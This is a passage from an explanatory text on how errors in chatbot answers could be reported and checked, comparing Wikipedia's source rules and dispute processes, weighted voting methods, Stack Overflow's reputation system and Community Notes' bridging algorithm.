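| Product, model version, date and settings | Name and version of the chatbot, 5 December 2026, web search and memory off | Finding where the answer came from |
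| Wrong claim | "The test is not mandatory" | Separating the error from the rest of the answer |
| Replacement | "The test is mandatory" | Giving the checker a claim to test |
| Evidence | The corrigendum's reference and date in the Official Journal, with the corrected sentence | Verification |
| Scope | The language version that the corrigendum corrects, and the date from which the rule applies | Avoiding a new error elsewhere |
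| Repeat tests | Same wrong answer in three new chats, each with different wording | Telling a learned error from a guess |
| Possible harm | A manufacturer skips a mandatory safety test | Deciding what to check first |
| Submitter's interest | Works for a packaging maker that would have to pay for the test | Judging possible bias |

The evidence entry should identify the document as a corrigendum and give its date, as in Gracia's side-by-side test. The interest entry can count in a correction's favour, as it does here, because the engineer is reporting a rule that costs the employer money.

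Few users would fill in all nine fields, and they shouldn't have to. The product already has the conversation, the model version, the settings and any pages it retrieved, and the developer can run the repeat tests. The engineer could supply just the wrong claim, the replacement and the corrigendum. A user who knows only that the answer looks wrong could leave the evidence field empty and send the report as a lead for someone else to check.

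## Checking corrections against published sources: Wikipedia

Whoever checks the packaging engineer's report may know nothing about plastics or the engineer's honesty. Wikipedia, the volunteer-written online encyclopaedia, has dealt with this problem since 2001. Almost anyone can change an article, and the people who check the change usually don't know the person who made it. They mostly check whether a reliable published source supports the change, rather than whether that person is an expert.

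### One disputed word

Yasuke was an African man who served Oda Nobunaga, a warlord in sixteenth-century Japan. According to a decision by Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee (2024), editors began to argue over whether the English Wikipedia should call him a samurai after news came in May 2024 that he would be a major character in a video game. The alternative was to call him a retainer without samurai status, as Signore Galilei (2026) explains in a blog post.

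Suppose an editor replaces "samurai" with "retainer" in a Wikipedia article. A filter compares the edit with patterns common in vandalism. A program called ClueBot NG then uses machine learning to estimate whether the edit is vandalism, and undoes it if so. Both tools look for vandalism, so a plausible one-word change will probably get past them.

People are more likely to catch it. Some volunteers watch the list of recent changes to the whole site, and others keep watchlists of articles they care about. Any of them can revert the edit, which restores the previous version, and the first editor can then revert the revert. The longest such exchange that researchers had found by 2020 was over the biography of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, Turkey's first president, where 20 users made 105 reverts. Wikipedia prohibits these exchanges, known as edit wars, and since 2004 it has limited how often one editor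 may revert the same page. The limit reportedly halved the number of reverts.

Editors who disagree about an article are supposed to discuss it on the article's talk page. If they can't agree there, one of them can open a request for comment. A bot then invites uninvolved editors, the discussion has a 30-day deadline, and at the end someone often summarizes what the participants agreed on.

In the meantime, an administrator (an editor with extra powers) can protect the page. Semi-protection limits editing to accounts that are at least four days old and have made at least ten edits. A stricter level requires thirty days and 500 edits, and full protection allows only administrators to edit. These thresholds keep out throwaway accounts but don't measure knowledge, so a historian of Japan who joined yesterday would have to ask someone else to make the change.

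| Step | Who may act | What stays on record |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Anyone, unless an administrator has protected the page | The old and new text, with the account and time |
| Automated check | Filters and approved bots | The filter's log and the bot's reverts |
| Patrol and revert | Anyone who can edit the page | The revert and any reason given |
| Talk page | Anyone, in most cases | The discussion |
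| Request for comment | Any editor | The arguments and any closing statement |
| Protection | Administrators, usually at an editor's request | The level of protection and its dates |
| Arbitration | A committee that editors elect | Findings, votes and sanctions |

An outsider can usually reconstruct who changed what on Wikipedia and why, although Wikipedia hides some edits, such as those that added US senators' home addresses to their articles in 2018. For example, Signore Galilei's post says the Yasuke dispute started in May 2025, but anyone can see from the committee's decision that it started a year earlier.

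### Arbitrators judge behaviour

The committee's decision on Yasuke is binding, but it deals with how the editors behaved. The arbitrators found, by ten votes to none, that the conflict was about whether to describe him as a samurai. Two of the principles they adopted allow heavier sanctions for editors who repeat disruptive behaviour and allow the committee to consider conduct outside Wikipedia if it affects the site. Arbitrators can ban an editor from a topic, but they generally leave the article's wording to the remaining editors.

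No one therefore has the final say in disputes over content, and many disputes never reach a clear result. Editors took 2,520 cases to the Dispute Resolution Noticeboard up to mid-2020. Of these, 237 ended in a resolution, 149 failed and 2,134 closed without a result. Many of the closed cases came from editors who had not yet tried other remedies, so the record is less damning than it looks. Requests for comment also stall, either because experienced editors ignore them or because they attract so many comments that nobody wants to close them. A formal mediation committee shut down in 2018 for lack of activity.

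When a dispute does have a winner, it may be the side with more time and a better command of the rules. An analysis of 5,414 editor profiles on contentious topics compared editors whose viewpoint tended to survive with those whose viewpoint did not. The winners were more likely to get opponents banned, cite Wikipedia policies and control which references an article used. The comparison can't rule out that they were also right more often. In debates over deleting articles, 1,218 of the more than 160,000 participants wrote over half of the comments. The packaging engineer might have better evidence about simulant D2 and still lose a long argument to someone more persistent.

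### What editors check

Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, a claim must have appeared in a reliable source before an editor can add it, even if the editor is certain it is true. Whoever adds or restores a claim must cite a source that directly supports it. Once someone has done this in good faith, anyone who removes the claim must explain the problem, for instance that the source is unreliable. Surprising claims need several high-quality sources. Where reliable sources disagree, the article should describe each view in proportion to its standing.

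Wikipedia editors usually reject blogs and other self-published work, but they make an exception for established experts who have already published work in the field through independent publishers.

This lets strangers check one another. A volunteer who has never heard of simulant D2 can compare the engineer's sentence with the corrigendum without judging the engineer's qualifications or motives, and the next person can repeat the check. History News Network's *Wikipedia's epistemological methods* says the rule can be read as a practical way for people of uneven ability to work together. It contrasts Wikipedia with Citizendium, a rival encyclopaedia that relied partly on the personal authority of its authors and editors.

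The check still requires editors to judge whether one text replaces another. If they treated the original regulation and its corrigendum as sources that disagree, they would present a cancelled rule as one side of a debate. Gracia's models failed to identify the replacement until the passages had labels.

### True facts without sources, and sources without facts

The obvious drawback of the rule is that it excludes true things nobody has published. Wikipedia defines "published" broadly enough to include documents in public archives and even inscriptions on tombstones. People may also cite their own websites for information about themselves, as long as it is not unduly self-serving and makes no claims about others. The user whose company ChatGPT credited to the wrong founder could perhaps meet the rule by naming the founder on the company's website. But a laboratory technician who finds that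 every handbook gives the wrong value for some material would have to publish the measurement first.

The rule also lets through errors that reliable sources share. The policy once described the threshold for inclusion as "verifiability, not truth". Editors have since dropped the phrase from the main text, and the Wikipedia essay *Verifiability, and truth* argues that content must also fit the known facts. But such essays are not binding, and an editor who believes all the sources are wrong still needs a published source to show it.

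Sometimes a published source got its information from Wikipedia. In 2006 *Rolling Stone* printed a story about the actor Halle Berry that relied on vandalism in her Wikipedia article. In 2012 British students added a false claim that Alan MacMasters had invented the electric toaster, and several newspapers and organisations later repeated it. A conscientious editor checking the claim could then have found published support for it. The verifiability policy prohibits citing Wikipedia, sites that copy it, or publications that rely on it, but newspapers rarely mention that a reporter used it.

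AI-written news sites make it harder to tell whether a source is independent. According to LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026), Wikipedia has found more than 30,000 references to 2,187 French-language sites that Next, a French news outlet, had identified as largely AI-generated. Some of the cited pages may be accurate, but an editor who checks a chatbot's answer against a chatbot-written page may be comparing one model's output with another's.

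### How long errors last

Editors and bots remove most vandalism quickly. A 2013 study estimated that without the bot ClueBot NG, vandalism would stay up twice as long on average. Subtler falsehoods can last for years, and three of the best-known hoaxes survived for different reasons.

In May 2005, an unregistered user created a two-sentence article with no sources about "Jar'Edo Wens", supposedly an Aboriginal Australian god. The article broke Wikipedia's verifiability rule from the first day, but nobody noticed the hoax until November 2014, because the rule only works when someone checks. The toaster hoax lasted from 2012 to July 2022, by which time outside publications seemed to confirm it.

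On the Chinese Wikipedia, a user called Zhemao wrote over 200 linked articles on medieval Russian history between 2012 and 2022. Zhemao posed as a scholar of the subject, used extra accounts, and invented details to fill the gaps in machine translations of Russian sources. Other editors could have caught this by reading the sources, but few readers of the Chinese Wikipedia can read Russian. Many of them probably trusted Zhemao's apparent expertise instead, though the source rule should make such trust unnecessary.

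These are only the hoaxes that somebody found, so we can't tell from them how many remain. Removing a falsehood from Wikipedia also doesn't remove its copies. In 2005, false and defamatory statements about the journalist John Seigenthaler stayed in his biography for four months. After the correction, they remained for another three weeks on sites that copied Wikipedia automatically. Editing Wikipedia also doesn't change the copies already in training datasets.

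### Searching for contradictions

Patrollers look mainly at new edits, so an old error on a quiet page may never come up. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues at Stanford, 2025) describes CLAIRE, a tool that looks for such errors by comparing articles. The paper defines a fact as inconsistent if a passage anywhere in the encyclopaedia contradicts it. CLAIRE takes one short factual statement at a time and uses a language model to search for related passages. It looks up ambiguous names and unfamiliar terms, searches again if necessary, and scores from 0 to 1 how likely the statement is to be inconsistent. A person then reads the evidence.

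In one case, a Wikipedia article gave 1515 as the year François de Bourbon-Montpensier became Duke of Châtellerault. A table in another article gave 1492, the year he was born. Someone who read only one of the articles would see nothing wrong.

To estimate how common these contradictions are, the researchers drew 700 facts at random from a November 2024 copy of the English Wikipedia. CLAIRE flagged 44, and human checkers confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the sample. The 99% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 5.0%, which would mean 37.6 million to 121.9 million facts across the encyclopaedia. The researchers treat 3.3% as a minimum because CLAIRE can miss contradictions. The figure differs from an error rate because one of two contradictory statements is usually true, and a false statement isn't counted if nothing else in the encyclopaedia contradicts it.

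History was among the worst subjects and mathematics among the best. The published rates by subject are hard to reconcile with the overall figure, since even mathematics, at 5.6%, is above it, so it is safer to use them only to rank the subjects. In a larger set of contradictions the team collected from prominent articles, more than half were conflicts between numbers, and 42% of those were off by one, often in a date.

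CLAIRE is much better at finding possible inconsistencies than at judging whether they are real. About half of the 44 facts it flagged turned out to be consistent. On a test set of 478 facts, it reached an AUROC of 75.1%, which means that it gives a randomly chosen inconsistent fact a higher score than a randomly chosen consistent one about three times in four, compared with half the time for random guessing.

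Editors still found the tool useful. Eight experienced editors each spent half an hour on one article with a browser extension that highlighted suspect claims, and half an hour on a different article with any other tools they liked, including chatbots. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with the extension. The researchers chose articles they knew contained several inconsistencies, so the gain might be smaller on an ordinary page.

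Contradictions within Wikipedia also affect anyone who uses it to grade a model. Semnani and colleagues found that other parts of Wikipedia contradict 7.3% of the claims marked as supported in FEVEROUS, a Wikipedia-based test set for fact-checking software. A checker who stops at the first matching article could therefore reject a correct answer or approve a false one.

Editors flag some of these problems themselves. *WikiContradict* (2024), a test of how models handle conflicting sources, drew on about 1,200 articles that editors had tagged as inconsistent or contradictory. The paper notes that people who turn Wikipedia into training data typically remove these tags. The model then learns from the disputed sentence without the warning. As with Gracia's labels, the paper did not test whether keeping the tags in training data would help.

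### Rules on AI-written text

Wikipedia's editors let AI point out problems but not write the articles. A guideline of 24 November 2025, quoted in Willison (2025), only told editors not to use language models to create new articles from scratch. On 20 March 2026 the editors replaced it with a ban on using language models to generate or rewrite article content, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and overwhelmingly supported the change. The Ukrainian Wikipedia adopted a similar rule in May, according to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026).

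Editors may still use a model for basic copyediting of their own writing and, under separate conditions, for translation. According to Wikipedia's information page on large language models, they may also ask it to look for faults, such as a summary box that disagrees with the article's text. A tool like CLAIRE fits these rules because it only flags possible errors for an editor. In June, Jimmy Wales still described the problem of AI hallucinations as "very, very bad", though he accepted that newer models had reduced it (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

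The ban departs from the usual principle that editors judge a claim by its source. An editor who removes a cited claim normally has to explain what is wrong with it. If the text is known to come from a language model, or almost certainly does, other editors can act against it without identifying a false statement, and whoever added it has to show that it complies. Editors can therefore remove an accurate, well-sourced paragraph because of how it was produced. The ban also gives people who use AI carefully a reason not to admit it.

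The argument for the ban is that Wikipedia relies on contributors to put in enough effort that others needn't clean up after them, and a model lets people add text without that effort. In early March 2026, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited other pages. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the new guideline, told Adair that an AI agent can run all day and cause far more disruption than a human editor. Since September 2026, the English Wikipedia has also warned people who paste in text that carries hidden traces of a major chatbot.

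A company that invited corrections to its model would have the same problem. Someone could generate thousands of reports with plausible citations in an afternoon, and a volunteer might need half an hour to check each one. If submitters had to quote the exact sentence in the source that supports their correction, software could confirm that the sentence exists before a person spends time on the report.

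### A public log for a model's corrections

Unlike a model's weights, a Wikipedia article has a text that everyone can read, a history of every version and a page for discussing it. When an editor changes "samurai" to "retainer", a reader can compare the two versions and undo the change. No line in the weights contains the rule on simulant D2, and training the model to fix that rule changes many weights that also affect other answers. Nobody can check the results the way editors check recent changes on Wikipedia, because each user sees only their own conversations.

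A developer could instead keep a public log of corrections outside the model. The entry for simulant D2 could be the engineer's report without the rest of the conversation, which may contain private details. Wikipedia's source rule would apply to such an entry almost unchanged. The engineer would have to supply the evidence, any volunteer could check it, and objections would go on a discussion page. Administrators could protect entries that people kept changing. A program like CLAIRE could compare each new entry with the rest of the log and flag any conflicts for a reviewer.

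Wikipedia's openness would be the main thing to copy. In *Grokipedia falls flat, but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia’s future*, Gildersleve (2025) contrasts Wikipedia, whose histories and discussions are public, with Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopaedia that hides its criteria for accepting users' suggestions.

The log would need a substitute for the comparison between old and new text. After each release, the developer could ask the model every question in the log, in several wordings, and publish the answers beside the entries. Readers could then see whether the correction about simulant D2 had taken effect and whether a later version had lost it. Reverting an entry would still change only the log, so if the model had already learned a false correction, the developer would have to repair it separately.

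Finding volunteers might be harder than building the log. A Wikipedia editor who notices a mistake can fix it and see the result immediately. Someone checking entries for a commercial chatbot would work unpaid for a company that might take months to act, if it acted at all. Publishing the log under a free licence, so that any developer could use it, would give volunteers a better reason to take part.

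The source rule works well for a treaty date or a corrected regulation, and for a benefit rate if the entry is dated, but facts that only one person knows would mostly fail it. Like Wikipedia, the log would have no final authority to settle contested claims. Wikipedia does not always need one, because an article can set out what each side's sources support. A log entry could do the same, and the model could then describe both positions instead of choosing one.

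## Counting votes and weighting voters: Stack Overflow

Wikipedia's editors are supposed to settle disputes by weighing sources and arguments. A company that gets thousands of corrections a day can't discuss each one, so it might have several reviewers vote on each instead. Suppose eleven volunteers vote on the packaging engineer's claim that the simulant D2 test is mandatory. How far the company should trust the majority depends on how accurate the volunteers are and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

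### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result about such votes. It applies to a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same probability $p$ of being right, and $p$ is above one half. The voters' errors are also independent, so learning that one voter is wrong tells you nothing about the others. Under these conditions, a majority of $n$ voters (an odd number, to avoid ties) is right with probability

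$$P_n = \sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

which rises towards 100% as the group grows. Take three voters who are each right 70% of the time. All three are right in 34.3% of cases and exactly two in 44.1%, so the majority is right in 78.4%. With eleven such voters the figure is about 92%.

If each voter is right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. The majority is right 35% of the time with three voters and 25% of the time with eleven.

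Independence is the harder condition to meet. If ten of the eleven volunteers copy the first one, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one voter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that shared evidence also correlates votes, so volunteers who never talk to each other can still make the same mistake. For example, all eleven might look up Regulation 10/2011 as first published and get it wrong, even if each of them is right about most regulations. Adding a twelfth volunteer who reads the same page would not help.

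The encyclopedia's entry therefore rejects the conclusion that a huge crowd is infallible in favor of the weaker claim that larger groups tend to do better. For corrections, asking voters what they read would help, because eleven votes based on one document are closer to one vote than to eleven. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, uses bridging to deal with another source of correlation, shared political views.

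### Giving better voters more weight

Reviewers also differ in accuracy. If their accuracies are known and their errors are independent, the best rule is a weighted vote in which a voter of accuracy $p$ has the weight

$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

as Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982, according to *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013).

| Accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
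| 70% | 0.85 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

Suppose one reviewer with 90% accuracy says the D2 test is mandatory, and five reviewers with 60% accuracy say it is optional. The single reviewer wins, with a weight of 2.20 against the five's combined 2.03. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the test is mandatory is now only 54%, and a sixth reviewer with 60% accuracy who said it was optional would reverse the result. Someone who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so their vote counts as evidence for the opposite answer. When all voters are equally accurate, their weights are equal, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that a simple majority is then the best rule.

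The formula requires an estimate of each reviewer's accuracy, and small samples make these estimates unreliable. A reviewer who has judged three corrections, all correctly, has a measured accuracy of 100%, which the formula turns into an infinite weight. A common fix is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to everyone's record. This reviewer then has four successes out of five, or 80%, and a weight of 1.39.

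### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Voting is needed because nobody knows the right verdict on most corrections. In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate the voters' accuracies and the right answers together. They were originally trying to work out patients' true answers from inconsistent records.

In a simplified version, three reviewers, Ana, Ben and Carl, each vote on the same ten corrections. All three agree on four. On the other six, one reviewer disagrees with the other two: Ana once, Ben once and Carl four times.

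1. Treat the majority verdict on each correction as provisionally true.
2. Score each reviewer against those verdicts. Ana and Ben get 90%, and Carl gets 60%.
3. Use these accuracies as weights and work out how likely each verdict is. Where Carl disagrees with the others, their verdict is 98% likely to be right. Where Ana disagrees with Ben and Carl, the majority verdict is only 60% likely to be right.
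4. Score the reviewers again, counting each verdict according to its probability. Carl drops to 52%.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing. Ana and Ben end up at about 89%, and Carl at 50%, which gives his vote no weight.

A simple majority would have let Carl decide the two corrections on which Ana and Ben disagree. This method treats both corrections as about equally likely to be right or wrong, so the company would know to send them to an expert.

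The full method gives each reviewer a table of error rates, which *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls a confusion matrix. The table can distinguish a reviewer who approves nearly everything from one who makes both kinds of mistake equally often. Step 3 then becomes

$$P(y_i = k \mid \text{votes}) \propto \pi_k \prod_m \theta_m(z_{im} \mid k)$$

where $y_i$ is the right verdict on correction $i$, $\pi_k$ is the share of corrections for which verdict $k$ is right, and $\theta_m(z_{im} \mid k)$ is how often reviewer $m$ gives the vote $z_{im}$ when $k$ is right. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method when voters have different patterns of error. It also describes an extension, GLAD, that estimates how difficult each item is, so that a vote on a very hard question counts for little even when it comes from a good reviewer.

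According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), the key assumption is that voters' responses are independent once the right answer is fixed. Sybil accounts, which one actor runs to look like many independent people, break this assumption. Suppose four honest reviewers are each right 80% of the time, and an attacker adds three accounts that always vote alike and are right only half the time. In the first round, the three accounts side with the majority more often than an honest reviewer does, because two others always vote with each of them. Over many corrections, the method estimates their accuracy at 79% and the honest reviewers' at 71%. With those weights, the three accounts outvote all four honest reviewers even when the four agree. In the second round, the estimates are 90% for the accounts and 58% for the honest reviewers, and the gap keeps growing.

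A simple majority vote would have done better, since four honest reviewers who agreed would still have outvoted three fake ones. Honest voters who rely on the same outdated page can distort the estimates in the same way. The company could mix in corrections it has already verified and score everyone on those, which would catch accounts that are right only half the time. But a patient attacker could vote honestly on everything except simulant D2, so the company would also have to look for accounts whose mistakes coincide too often.

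### When most people are wrong

None of these methods helps much if a few people know the right answer and everyone else shares a mistake. The "surprisingly popular" method, which Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published in 2017, tries to find the informed minority by also asking each voter to predict what share of the other voters will choose each answer.

Suppose that 60% of reviewers say the D2 test is optional, having read the regulation as first published. They see no reason for anyone to disagree, so they predict that 90% will say the same. The other 40% say the test is mandatory because they know about the corrigendum. They also know it is easy to miss, so they predict that 75% will say "optional". The average prediction for "optional" is $0.6 \times 90\% + 0.4 \times 75\% = 84\%$, but only 60% gave that answer, so it is less popular than people expected. "Mandatory"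 got 40% of the votes against a predicted 16%, so the method picks it.

The method works here because the people who know the right answer also know about the common mistake. It can fail for the same reason, since people with a fringe belief often know that most others reject it. If 10% of voters hold such a belief and voters predict, on average, that 4% will, the fringe belief wins. Sybil accounts could also vote for a false answer while predicting that hardly anyone else will. The method is probably most useful for finding disputed corrections to review, since a surprisingly popular answer suggests that somebody has seen evidence others missed.

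### How Stack Overflow decides whose vote counts

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that opened in 2008, uses votes to rate answers and keeps a public record of the approval each user has earned, called reputation. Anyone with an account can ask or answer a question. Other users vote each answer up or down, and its score is the number of upvotes minus the number of downvotes. The person who asked can also mark one answer as accepted. An upvote on an answer earns its author 10 points of reputation, and users with enough reputation gain powers over other people's posts.

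| Reputation | What a user may do |
|---|---|
| None needed | Suggest edits to other people's posts |
| 15 | Vote posts up |
| 125 | Vote posts down |
| 2,000 | Edit other people's posts without review |
| 3,000 | Stand for election as a moderator, with certain badges |
| 20,000 | Help delete other people's posts, as a "trusted user" |

*How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (Fischer, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the thresholds for voting and for trusted users. The threshold for moderators comes from a guide on Meta Stack Exchange, where users discuss how the sites work. At first the company left people to learn about these powers from one another. It began publishing a page on each power in 2010, according to Stack Overflow's *membership has its privileges* (2010).

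A Stack Overflow user whose answers have received two hundred upvotes can edit other people's answers without review, whatever topics the upvotes came from. Someone who earned them by helping people with web page layouts can rewrite an answer about encryption. A cryptographer with a new account can only suggest an edit to that answer, and can't downvote it if it's wrong.

### Who reviews the edits

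A suggested edit goes into a queue, where reviewers generally apply it after two votes to approve and discard it after two votes to reject. They can also improve the edit before applying it. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (Shanto, Asaduzzaman and colleagues, 2026) examined 3.9 million suggested edits made up to May 2023, of which reviewers accepted 84%.

The researchers read 690 rejected edits to find out why reviewers had turned them down. About 53% made little real improvement, most often a minor change of formatting, and another 20% used the edit box for something else, such as a question or a comment. Only 26% introduced something incorrect or harmful, so most of the rejected edits in the sample wasted reviewers' time without threatening the accuracy of an answer. Contributors have some reason to submit trivial edits, because each accepted edit earns them reputation.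 A company that paid or ranked people by the number of their corrections it accepted could expect many trivial corrections too.

Shanto and colleagues compared 35 features and found that the share of a user's earlier edits that reviewers had accepted best distinguished accepted edits from rejected ones. They then trained a model to predict rejections, so that reviewers could look at the riskiest edits first. At one setting, reviewers would catch 81% of the edits that deserved rejection by prioritising 52% of all edits. At a stricter setting, they would catch 42% by prioritising 15%. In a separate test, GPT-4o and two open models, all from 2024, caught 24–31% when given no training examples, compared with 78% for the researchers' model.

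In this study, an edit "deserved rejection" if the reviewers rejected it, so the results don't show how often two reviewers approved a false statement. Users of the site have complained that trivial edits get through. A model trained on past decisions would also learn any habits the reviewers had, including undue suspicion of people with a poor or short record.

### Bad answers with high scores

Bad code often fails when someone runs it, but working code can still be insecure, and the person who copies it may see no sign of the problem. Fischer and colleagues examined 1,429 answers containing Java security code posted on the site between 2008 and 2017. By their security standards, 644 (45%) were insecure.

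The insecure answers had an average score of 14 and the secure ones 5, but a test comparing how the two groups ranked found no significant difference ($p = 0.97$). A few very popular answers could have raised the insecure average. People often cite the averages as evidence that voters prefer insecure code, but the safer conclusion is that scores didn't help readers pick the secure answers. Acceptance didn't help either, since 239 of the 536 accepted answers (again 45%) were insecure.

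Reputation did a little better. Of 208 answers from trusted users, 71 (34%) were insecure, and the paper's totals imply a rate of about 47% for everyone else. Across all the answers, a randomly chosen user who gave a secure answer would have a higher reputation than a randomly chosen user who gave an insecure one only about 53% of the time.

The worst results were for SSL/TLS, the technology that encrypts web connections, where 355 of 505 answers were insecure. A program stops with an error if it can't confirm a server's identity, and a popular fix was to turn off the check. This removes the error, which satisfies the person who asked, but it also lets an attacker impersonate the server. In the largest group of near-identical insecure answers, the people who asked had accepted 13 of 32, and only one answer warned against using the code in a real product. An earlier study had found insecure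 code from Stack Overflow in 196,403 Android apps.

Some of this code was acceptable when its authors posted it, because researchers discovered the weaknesses later. Votes don't expire, so an outdated answer keeps the score it earned when it was right. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, collected 52,177 answers that another user had apparently called obsolete in a comment. They checked a sample by hand and found that about a quarter were false alarms. They then studied 669 obsolete answers and found that users had updated only 20.5% of them.

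In the larger set, 44.1% of the answers were accepted, and the researchers found no case in which the asker had moved the acceptance mark to a better answer. The comments usually gave evidence, such as a version number, so in many cases someone had noticed and verified the problem but nobody had changed the answer. In 58.4% of cases, the comment came within a day of the answer, which suggests that the answer was already out of date when it was posted. That share is probably lower among obsolete answers in general, since an old answer that nobody reads gets no comments.

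Findings about the site also go out of date. Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, repeated six security studies with newer data, and four of them gave significantly different results. In one example, code posted in January 2013 had three security weaknesses, and users fixed two of them only after December 2018. The two studies that held up both concerned the misuse of encryption in Java. Jallow and Bugiel suggest this may be because only specialists can find and fix such errors. If so, more votes from ordinary programmers wouldn't have helped.

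### Voting rings

Because reputation brings status and powers, some users cheat to get it. Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues (2021), in *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow*, read 1,697 posts in which users discussed cheating and found six methods. The most common was the voting ring, whose members repeatedly vote for one another's posts. One post described students who created dozens of accounts, used some to ask poor questions and others to answer them with mostly plagiarised text, and then voted all of it up. Other users offered a bounty, a reward for a good answer taken from their own reputation, and gave it to a friend. Some voted down the posts of people who had criticised them.

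The researchers wrote two detection programs. One looks for small groups of users who mostly deal with each other and answer so quickly that outsiders have little chance to join in. The other looks for sudden jumps in a user's reputation. Stack Overflow had removed reputation from about 60–80% of the users the programs flagged. The rest may have been innocent, or the site may have missed them, since it often penalised one or two members of a suspected ring and left the others alone.

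Both programs check relationships between accounts, which the accuracy formulas do not use. A company that collects votes on corrections would need similar checks, which require keeping some history for each account. If it collected only anonymous thumbs-down ratings, it would have little to compare.

### AI-written answers and a shrinking site

Stack Overflow banned answers written by ChatGPT in December 2022, days after the chatbot's release. The answers were too often wrong and, as on Wikipedia, took far less effort to post than to check. In June 2023 many of the site's elected moderators went on strike, partly because the company had restricted their power to remove posts they suspected were AI-written. The two sides reached an agreement that August. Users had chosen the moderators to decide such cases, but the company could overrule them because it owned the site.

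By then programmers were already taking their questions elsewhere. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that users asked 207,169 questions in March 2014, the busiest month; 109,120 in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out; and 969 in September 2026. Nearly half of the fall came before ChatGPT. The counts leave out deleted questions, and moderators have had longer to delete the old ones, so the true decline is probably steeper.

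Many of the most experienced users are leaving too. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study that followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that high-reputation users were withdrawing at an accelerating rate. The company disputes that the site is dying. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) reports that one of its executives argued that people now reach the same knowledge in other ways.

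That may be true of the existing answers, and it makes their accuracy matter more. But if a chatbot passes on an answer from 2013 that no longer works, the programmer who discovers the problem is in a private conversation and may never visit the page to downvote the answer or comment on it. The answer keeps its old score, and fewer experts are around to challenge it.

### What reputation measures

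Stack Overflow describes reputation as "a rough measurement of how much the community trusts you". More exactly, it adds up other users' approval of what someone has posted. How well that predicts accuracy depends on the subject and on whether voters could tell a good answer from a bad one. Fischer and colleagues describe an Android expert in the top 2% of users by reputation who had posted nine insecure pieces of code, apparently without knowing they were insecure. Reputation was a poor guide to this user's knowledge of security, even though it fairly reflected their knowledge of Android.

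A company that weighted people's votes on corrections could avoid part of this problem by recording, separately for each subject, how often each person's earlier judgments had proved correct when checked. The packaging engineer's record on food-contact rules would then affect the weight of their vote on simulant D2 but not on tax law. Splitting records by subject makes each one shorter, so the estimates become less certain, and many knowledgeable people would have no record at all. The engineer may report only one error in a lifetime, which would leave the company with no past accuracy to weigh, so someone would have to read the corrigendum.

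## Requiring agreement between opposed groups: Community Notes

People who share a political outlook tend to make the same mistakes. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X (formerly Twitter), tries to solve this by bridging, where a judgment is accepted only if people who usually disagree with each other support it. Twitter launched the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch, and at first displayed the notes that a large majority of raters found helpful. It switched to bridging in March 2022. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that moderation became less polarised afterwards. Raters saw a banner announcing the change, so some may have started to rate notes differently.

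### From proposal to display

Suppose someone posts on X that makers of food packaging are allowed to skip the test with simulant D2. A contributor to Community Notes can propose a note of up to 280 characters, stating that the test is mandatory and linking to the corrigendum. Other contributors then rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.

Community Notes contributors need a verified phone number and an account at least six months old (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi et al., 2025, *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*). New contributors can only rate notes. Under rules Twitter introduced in 2022, they can write notes after earning a score of five by reliably distinguishing helpful notes from unhelpful ones. On Stack Overflow, by contrast, people earn privileges through other users' approval of their posts.

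Every note starts with the status "needs more ratings". Once at least five people have rated it, X shows it to everyone under the post if its score is high enough. The status can change for two weeks and then locks. Contributors can also write notes defending a post as accurate, but X never displays those. X publishes the code and the data, so outsiders can recalculate any note's score.

### How the score works

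Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model that produces the score. It predicts the rating that rater $u$ gives note $n$, from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

$\mu$ is a global average. The rater's intercept, $i_u$, measures how generous that rater is, and the note's intercept, $i_n$, is the note's score. The factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, so their product raises the prediction when both are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The model infers raters' positions from how they have rated other notes. X doesn't ask raters about their politics, but the resulting scale typically matches political orientation, according to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

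A program fits all these numbers at once by minimising

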